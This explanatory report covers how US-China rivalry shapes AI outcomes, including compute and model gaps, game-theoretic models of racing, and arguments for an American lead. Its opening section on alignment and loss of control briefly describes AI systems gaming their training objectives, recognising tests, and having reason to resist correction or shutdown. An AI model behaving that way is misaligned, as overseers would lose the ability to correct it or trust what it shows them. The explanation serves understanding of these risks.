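# How competition between nations shapes the choice of AI futures

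## The rivalry, the technology and the outcomes at stake

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments see the technology as a source of economic and military power. Many researchers expect far more powerful systems, and some expect them within a decade. If they are right, a state that fears that a rival will build them first may develop them faster and with less care than it otherwise would.

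### The technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled people, but the exact standard varies. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires performance at the level of the most competent humans. People can therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether AGI is here, and a few writers hold that it already is.

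Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. (In 2026 the US administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, which is a different usage.) AGI could lead to superintelligence quickly, because AI that is good at AI research would help build better AI, which would be better still at the research, and so on. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible in the work coding agents now do. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas take time to get through procurement and production. If each advance does speed up the next, a lead of a few months could become enormous.

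Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. This is hard because developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well on a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find ways to score well that nobody wanted. Good behaviour in training doesn't reveal which goal a system has, because many goals would produce the same behaviour. The strongest current systems can also often tell when someone is testing them.

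Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI. The AI need not be malicious or conscious. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without an off switch, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction. How likely this is remains an open question. Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which Rendall and colleagues quote, found no ground for extreme confidence either way. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, no one can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but that did not make them improbable.

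An aligned system does what its makers want. Solving alignment would therefore not stop a government that wants to rule its neighbours from using AI to do so.

### Five outcomes

Rivalry between states could raise or lower the chance of each of these:

- One state dominates. It reaches superintelligence early enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. CNAS doubts that this would follow automatically. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, at a tolerable cost, and the conversion might fail.
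- Several powers share control. More than one state has advanced AI and none can subdue the others. Espionage is one reason to expect this, since a stolen lead is no longer a lead.
- People lose control of AI. In that case it hardly matters which country built the system.
- The transition is fought over. A state that sees its rival pulling away sabotages the rival's program or attacks it, or an existing quarrel boils over. Taiwan is the obvious candidate, because a large share of the world's advanced chips come from there.
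- Development slows by agreement. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues for a détente built on AI arms control, with the nuclear agreements of the Cold War as his model.

Domination, shared control and loss of control are AI futures, meaning lasting states of the world after advanced AI. They are defined by who holds power, by what values, and whether people remain in charge. War and agreed delay are ways to reach one of these futures. A transition is "contested" if states fight over it, through sabotage or armed force, regardless of who wins. It is "poor" if it ends in loss of control, or in domination by a state that uses its position badly. A transition can be both, for instance if a war pushes each side to deploy systems it doesn't trust. Shared control and agreed delay are in themselves neither contested nor poor, though hostile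 powers that share control could still fight later.

That definition depends partly on what counts as "badly", and few people who want their own country to get there first would call the resulting world a bad one.

### Where the two countries stand

US companies have the strongest models. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

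The newest estimate of the gap dates from December 3, 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka measured how much earlier a public proprietary model had first matched the best open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on a common index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, now led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

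This kind of lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag has grown by a day each day since and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka also counts only public models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. "Open-weight" is also not quite the same as "Chinese", since some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

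Other measurements mostly give a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI compared the two countries directly, in figures from around the end of 2025, and found that every frontier model since 2023 was American. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at four months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. In July, CAISI judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, about level overall with an OpenAI model from the previous December.

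The gap also varies by task. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, July 2026). Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the later GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind.

Some accounts say the US lead is nearly gone. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said Moonshot's earlier model had all but erased it in July, but based this on a ranking in front-end coding, a single skill. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent. A gap can look smaller as a percentage than in months. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about 8 percent below Claude Fable 5.2, a gap that Raschka measures as three months. A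 lead of roughly three to eight months in public models seems a fair reading of the evidence.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's Ben Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centers, which the chip designer Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much electrical power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's chip sales which chips would fill the racks. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if the figure for Colossus 2 is right. Only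 two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger* projects that another building will come into use in late December 2026, bringing the Horinger site to about 104,000 H100-equivalents, and that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028. Even so, Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

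Comparing individual sites is a poor way to compare whole countries. Broader figures also put the United States ahead, but they differ on how far. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and find that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. The analysts Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, compare the power capacity of data centers of every kind and find a much smaller gap, with 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026 and over 24 in China.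 Neither comparison gives national totals for AI, because Nvidia sells to much of the world, Chinese developers do not rely on Huawei alone, and many data centers do no AI work. The true ratio is probably between two to one and twenty-five to one.

So far, then, a large American advantage in hardware has bought a lead of months in models.

### Four ideas about rivalry

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between holding back (slowing or pausing AI development) and racing (developing AI as fast as possible, giving up some safety to arrive first). The numbers in the table are invented. In each cell, the first number shows how good the result is for A, and the second how good it is for B.

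| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both fare worse than if they had both kept quiet.

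A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The only one in the table is for both sides to race. If both held back, either could raise its payoff to 4 by racing instead. A promise to hold back therefore gives little assurance unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

If each 4 becomes a 2, a state that races alone still beats its rival but gains less than it would from shared restraint, perhaps because it may lose control of a system it built in a rush. Both racing is still a Nash equilibrium, since a state that held back alone would drop from 1 to 0. Both holding back is now an equilibrium too, since a state that broke away would drop from 3 to 2. This is the trust game, better known as the stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or either can settle for a hare alone.

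In the trust game, each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If being left behind is a disaster, worth −3 instead of 0, holding back is worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), and *p* has to exceed four fifths. Fear of coming second makes restraint much harder, even though neither state gains more from racing than before and racing alone is still worth less than mutual restraint.

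Much of the disagreement about AI rivalry is about which of these games the states are playing. The answer depends on how large the winner's prize is and how likely a rushed system is to spoil it. Whether either state is really racing is a separate question, and so is how formal models treat degrees of safety between the two extremes.

In a security dilemma, what one state does to be safe makes its rival less safe, so both arm. This adds a difficulty that the table leaves out, because A cannot see B's numbers. AI can easily create such a dilemma. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into a rival's systems, and the rival can't be sure which the owner intends. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may sincerely disagree about who is ahead. Two states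 that would both prefer restraint can still end up racing because each mistakes the other's precautions for a bid to win.

### Companies and states

Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among about five companies ("perhaps just two—at most a dozen") and the other between two superpowers. People often conflate them, and some have an interest in doing so. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order for voluntary reviews of new models, saying it might hinder America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version in June. Both the committee and Trump cited competition with a foreign state as a reason against closer government oversight of companies.

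Companies would compete for customers, investors and engineers even without China. According to Epoch AI's figures, every time the lead changed hands between 2023 and the end of 2025, it passed from one American company to another. The leading US companies also answer to a government that can change their payoffs. Suppose the government fines any company that cuts corners on safety, reducing the payoff from racing by 2 whatever the others do. The 4 in the table becomes 2 and the 1 becomes −1. Holding back is then the better choice whether or not a competitor races, so no company has to trust another's good intentions.

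States have no government above them, so any limits on them must come from themselves or one another. The rivalry between companies is connected to the rivalry between states because a law that slows every American company also looks to Beijing like the United States holding back. Whether that restraint is a mistake or an opening for mutual restraint depends on the incentives the two states face.

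## Whether the United States and China are racing toward superintelligence

The United States and China are racing toward superintelligence only if both want it and each is hurrying because of the other, giving up safety to get there first. A government can spend heavily on AI and want to lead the world in it without doing this. The evidence up to December 2026 suggests that this description is probably false of the Chinese government and only partly true of the American one, although people in Washington often treat it as obvious that China is racing. The description fits a handful of American companies much better.

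### American aims

The clearest official call for a race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Two months later, Katzke and Futerman (2025) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the proposal had not yet had much influence on policy. Most US politicians wanted only a general technological lead over China.

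*Winning the Race*, the action plan that the White House published in July 2025, opens by declaring the country "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". It is less clear what winning would mean. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu, a critic of the race story, points out in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) that the plan seeks dominance through wide adoption of American technology, with fewer regulations, faster building and more government purchases of AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, has dismissed the idea that AGI is imminent as a harmful distraction that events have all but disproved. Advisers who think AGI is far off are not really racing toward superintelligence, but they may still refuse to slow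 American companies down, which could have much the same effect on safety.

President Trump talks about rivalry in general terms. He didn't specify what there is to win in either of the two remarks that Rendall and colleagues quote from September 2026, when he was playing down calls for a slowdown: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so."

### Chip sales as evidence of intent

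If US officials believed that superintelligence was close and that the first country to build it would take everything, they would have a strong reason to keep the best chips out of China, which has much less computing power than the United States. The Biden administration roughly followed that logic. It restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Axios later reported, based on private conversations with senior officials, that they had judged every move by whether it would keep China behind in AI.

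The Trump administration's record is harder to interpret. In April 2025 it halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, then reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It later agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, one of the company's most powerful chips. The chips travelled through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Rendall and colleagues treat the H200 decision as a sign that the US government has not consistently been racing.

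Few of the chips shipped at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deliveries picked up later, and in its third quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), so the halt is weak evidence about either government's intentions.

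Washington tightened its rules in the same week. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since November 19, that closes a gap in the older controls. Those controls covered shipments of chips but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. Data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for their advanced chips. Most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, because US officials fear they will be diverted.

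Different parts of the U.S. government seem to want different things. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd because the bureau is in charge of export controls. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on a company suspected of diverting chips to China because he wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump also described relations with China as very good and said he could see both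 sides of the dispute.

The sales can be defended as a way of competing. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. That makes sense in a years-long contest for market share but little sense in a short race to superintelligence, because the chips help a Chinese laboratory immediately, while any damage to China's chip industry comes later. People who do see a short race were unhappy with the sales. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith called computing power China's "principal chokepoint" and complained that American policy and enforcement had drifted.

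The sales are therefore fairly good evidence that the US government is not deliberately racing toward superintelligence. They don't suggest that it is cautious about AI, since the same administration has repeatedly cited China as a reason not to regulate American companies.

### Chinese plans and Chinese companies

China has publicly sought to lead in AI since at least 2017, when its State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in the field by 2030. In October 2018, Xi Jinping ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). It is unclear whether those technologies include superintelligence.

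The most comprehensive statement of China's national strategy is AI Plus, a State Council programme of August 2025 for spreading AI through the economy. Its most urgent aims are growth and coping with demographic change, and Liu found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI, but only in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That wording does not suggest a crash programme. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Brookings fellow Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal and want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Brookings).

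Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who endorses it may mean a tool with many uses rather than a machine that outthinks people.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, reads the record very differently. It argues that Beijing and several provinces have built AGI into local initiatives since 2020, that AI Plus set targets linked to AGI, and that the Communist Party sees frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy as reinforcing each other. The last point is a good one, since officials who compare AI to electricity may also want the best models in the world. The claim about AI Plus is harder to accept if the document never uses the term AGI.

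China's decisions about computing power are better evidence of whether it is racing than the words it uses. A state-led push for AGI would have to pool scarce chips, and Liu reports no concerted move to do so. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let in H200s only under case-by-case licences, and that most of the chips the United States had licensed for ByteDance and Tencent, reportedly up to 100,000 for each company, had to stay outside the mainland. If Beijing expected the next two years to be decisive, it would surely have taken all the chips it could get. Rationing them is consistent with wanting a domestic chip industry and expecting Washington to change its export policy again.

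Some Chinese executives do talk about superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap that leads beyond AGI to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment over three years. Leaders of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they are pursuing AGI. Wu's roadmap is good evidence about Alibaba but not about the Chinese state, because a company that sells cloud computing has its own reasons to promise a great deal. The investment is also modest by American standards. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion, an average of about $160 billion per company, which is roughly nine times Alibaba's yearly figure.

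Low spending does not prove low ambition, though. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named the shortage of advanced chips as the main constraint on what they want to do. Chan describes how their engineers have worked around it. DeepSeek, for example, developed a method that reduces the computing power and memory a standard model needs, and other Chinese laboratories have adopted it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories because they have fewer chips and less capital. Part of the apparent difference in goals may therefore be a difference in resources.

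Some of the difference seems to come from conviction. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner, think true AGI will have to act in the physical world, for instance through robots. American Affairs notes that this "embodied" approach appears in the Five-Year Plan.

### Who promotes the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, writes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of China racing to superintelligence, and to the lasting dominance that would follow, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He traced the story's history with Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), a study of technology companies as power brokers between the two countries. Liu's article draws largely on that study.

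Their account begins around 2017, when, according to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts in the same period. The Pentagon's funding request for AI more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. When the White House asked for comments on its action plan, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright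 rules on training data.

People have used the need to beat China to justify many policies, some of them contradictory. Anthropic has called for tighter export controls because of China, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, including China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu it was an open secret in Washington that almost any proposal can succeed if its backers mention China.

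All this is convincing about motives, but it does not show that the story is false. People who profit from a warning are sometimes right, and Liu accepts that some of those who tell the story are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Liu also discloses that the main funder of *Transformer* is one of the organisations that, by this account, influenced the Biden administration's thinking. The case that China is not racing has to rest on China's own record, which supports it fairly well. The phrase "almost entirely" looks a little dated now that executives like Wu announce roadmaps to superintelligence, although wanting the technology is different from wanting to dominate the world with it.

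Companies are racing toward AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the claim that "the race to AGI that exists is between predominantly US-headquartered companies". Those companies say they want AGI, spend on the scale it seems to require, and fear coming second, mostly to each other.

### Hidden and changing intentions

A government that meant to sprint for superintelligence might leave that goal out of its published plans and talk about factories instead. The original Manhattan Project was secret. But a secret programme would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and analysts can already estimate the capacity of Chinese data centers from satellite images. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, though there are smaller signs of caution, such as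 a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. A hidden project large enough to overtake the American companies seems unlikely at present.

The possibility that Beijing will change its mind is more serious. Chinese companies already train models that are only months behind the best, and the state could direct money and chips toward them. CNAS examined Beijing's interest in AGI from four perspectives and found mixed evidence. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". American planners cannot safely assume that this will still be true in five years.

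This is a doubtful argument for racing. If Beijing changed its mind, it would still need advanced chips, so the United States would probably have some warning. And if Chinese aims can change, American conduct could help change them. Chinese planners face the same problem with the United States, whose government has repeatedly changed direction on chip exports and declares global dominance to be its goal, and whose companies openly pursue superintelligence. On published statements alone, they have better grounds for suspicion than the Americans do.

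### How a false belief can start a real race

Suppose that both governments would prefer mutual restraint, as in the trust game, and that American officials wrongly believe that China is racing. The mistake could become true as follows:

1. American officials act on the belief. They restrict chip exports, oppose rules that might slow their own companies, and announce that they intend to dominate.
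2. Chinese officials see these measures but can't see the reason for them. A frightened government and an ambitious one would do much the same things.
3. The Chinese officials conclude that the United States is unlikely to hold back. They may also conclude that coming second would be worse than they had thought, since Washington would hardly go to such lengths over an ordinary technology.
4. China speeds up, and people there who argue for caution lose influence.
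5. American officials see China speeding up and take it as proof that they were right all along.

Fear of coming second can by itself lead a country to race. In the trust game, holding back was the better choice only if the chance that the rival would hold back exceeded 0.5, or 0.8 if being left behind would be a disaster. Chinese officials who put the chance of American restraint at 0.7 would therefore hold back at first. If American alarm then persuaded them that second place would be disastrous, they would race, even though they trusted Washington as much as before.

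In 2018 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both the story of an AI race and an actual race carry risks. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) similarly argued that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely. The Cold War missile gap is the usual precedent.

Some of the steps have already taken place, certainly the first. There is some evidence for the fourth from Samm Sacks, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its action plan. A Chinese participant there remarked that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's comment, but it describes the mechanism exactly. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), the analyst Paul Triolo points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside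 China and to Beijing's restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals, and concludes that the race now looks like a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" of American controls and Chinese escalation.

Triolo's conclusion goes too far. Chip factories and mineral bans are part of a wider conflict over trade and technology, and China would probably want its own chips even if nobody had ever mentioned AGI. The loop is complete only when the Chinese state adopts superintelligence as a goal and races toward it, and there is no good evidence of that yet. So far, China's public documents have gone from not mentioning AGI in AI Plus to including one cautious phrase about it in the Five-Year Plan. This could be an early stage of the loop or an ordinary response to a technology that keeps improving.

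The usual reply, as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes, is that China would race whatever the United States did. If so, American restraint would gain nothing. The claim is hard to test once the United States has acted on it, because a China that raced under American pressure would look just like a China that had always meant to. It is easier to test now. American companies have been racing one another toward AGI for several years, and the Chinese government has not joined in. This counts against the claim, though less than it would if China had plenty of chips.

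Even sensible precautions by one country can push the other to race. CNAS, which doubts that AGI is Beijing's main aim, still advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. An American planner might see both measures as insurance, but a Chinese official who read the advice would have good reason to want AGI sooner.

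### Europe's own position

Europe's plans for 2026 do not fit the common American framing of the race as "the West" against China. Xinhua reported that when EU leaders met in Dublin in November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centers) at a cost of about €30 billion. She put the cost of Europe's wider goal, technological sovereignty, at €500 billion or more. In August, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) described the gigafactories as mostly unfunded. Four American companies plan to spend about twenty times the gigafactories' cost on AI in a single year.

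The money is also meant to buy sovereignty, which means depending less on foreign technology, much of it American. At the end of November, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 and concentrating on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics, according to EUbusiness. This is closer to AI Plus than to anything in Silicon Valley. The envoy also warned that Europe risks falling further behind, so Europeans fear losing too, but they fear losing industry. Späth (2026), *The Great AI Game*, an Austrian policy analysis that a Vienna institute produced with the country's defence ministry, has the subtitle "The Race That Isn't One".

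American politicians do not always count Europe on their side either. Senator Ted Cruz has argued that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Allies also do not always give Washington the help it wants. Triolo writes that the export controls of 2022 drew Japan and the Netherlands into the contest unwillingly, and that in 2025 both were still resisting parts of them. ABC News reports that senators have since proposed to compel the two countries to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

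Europe has too little computing power to win a race to superintelligence, and it could not stop one by holding back alone. But the Netherlands and Japan make equipment that chipmakers need, so how far the United States can slow China depends partly on their governments, which have not accepted the American account of the race.

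## The argument for getting there first

Someone can accept that China is not racing toward superintelligence today and still think that the United States should get there first. The argument is about what China might do later, and how much power the technology would give it. It has four steps:

1. Superintelligence would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. If the United States doesn't build it soon, someone else will.
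3. An authoritarian state that built it first could make its rule permanent.
4. Democracies should therefore be in the lead when it arrives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for technological and other advantages great enough to allow "complete world domination". A state with the best army in the world doesn't have this advantage if a rival can still destroy its cities.

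### The case as its supporters make it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the case in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The essay *The Free World Must Prevail* supports the first step with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects billions of AI scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Each year would then bring more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's.

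He thinks this would be enough to defeat even a nuclear power. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. If AI improved itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

On the second step, Aschenbrenner assumes that the Chinese government will mobilise once it understands what is coming. China could then catch up by building more than the United States and stealing its algorithms. In ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. His forecast about chips has not held up well so far. He saw a reasonable chance that China could make them on a large scale within a few years, but more than two years later Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. Chinese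 models have nevertheless stayed only months behind American ones, partly through copying, which is closer to what he feared.

The third step is that machines built to obey would remove a check on dictators. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police, who sometimes refused orders or joined a revolt. Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and because a permanent regime could never correct its mistakes.

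Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, turned the fourth step into policy proposals. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a lead in AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the idea, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called for an end to sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China, arguing that the next several years are likely to be critical.

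Amodei set out the coalition in more detail that June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Other countries could join when they met the standards, and ideally every country would. He compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

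*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts Amodei among those who favour racing, which it takes to mean trying to slow competitors while refusing to slow oneself down. He does want to slow China, but his June essay also asks for a law that would let the government block American models that fail safety tests, so this isn't quite a plan to go as fast as possible. *2028* (2026), published by his company, Anthropic, objects to the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy, since a chip ban holds back its Chinese competitors. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai stresses such interests in its reading of the June essay.

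In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed, one that doesn't depend on who wins. She thinks that the period before AGI, when neither state knows what the other has, is the most dangerous, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. But racing states have strong reasons to hide their best ideas from each other, so the race might be fast without being open.

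### How a lead could buy safety

Supporters of an American lead mostly agree that a close race would be dangerous. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were neck and neck at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing, and basically nothing would stop them. He therefore sees no conflict between worrying about races and wanting export controls.

A state that is well ahead can stop for a while without losing its lead. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States might have to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe. With a lead of two years, it could use part of that time for the delay, but with two months it would have no margin. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

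Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to use its lead to negotiate a settlement. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He doubts that an earlier treaty would hold, because each side would be too tempted to cheat if a few months' advantage could be decisive.

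Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead, meaning China would need twelve months to catch up through its own work. This number and the others here are invented.

| | Months |
|---|---|
| Lead if China worked alone | 12 |
| Time China saves by copying American models' answers | −3 |
| Time China saves by stealing research | −3 |
| Lead that remains | 6 |
| Reserve, in case China is further along than it seems | −2 |
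| Available for safety work | 4 |

Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would use up the reserve too, and the two countries would finish at the same time. If spies stole the trained model itself, the United States would lose almost all of its lead and might not find out in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They don't expect this to be fixed quickly.

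Twelve months is also generous. The current lead in public models is about three to eight months, which already reflects any copying and theft so far. A six-month delay now would use up most or all of that lead.

The four months would improve safety only if the United States chose to spend them on safety work. Suppose that a month of this work lowers the chance of losing control by 3 percentage points but raises the chance that China gets there first by 5. If officials think a Chinese victory would be half as bad as losing control, the added risk is equivalent to 2.5 points, which is less than the 3-point reduction, so they should spend the month on safety. If they think the two would be equally bad, the added risk counts as the full 5 points, and they should press on. The people most convinced by the third step of the argument are therefore the least likely to use a lead for safety.

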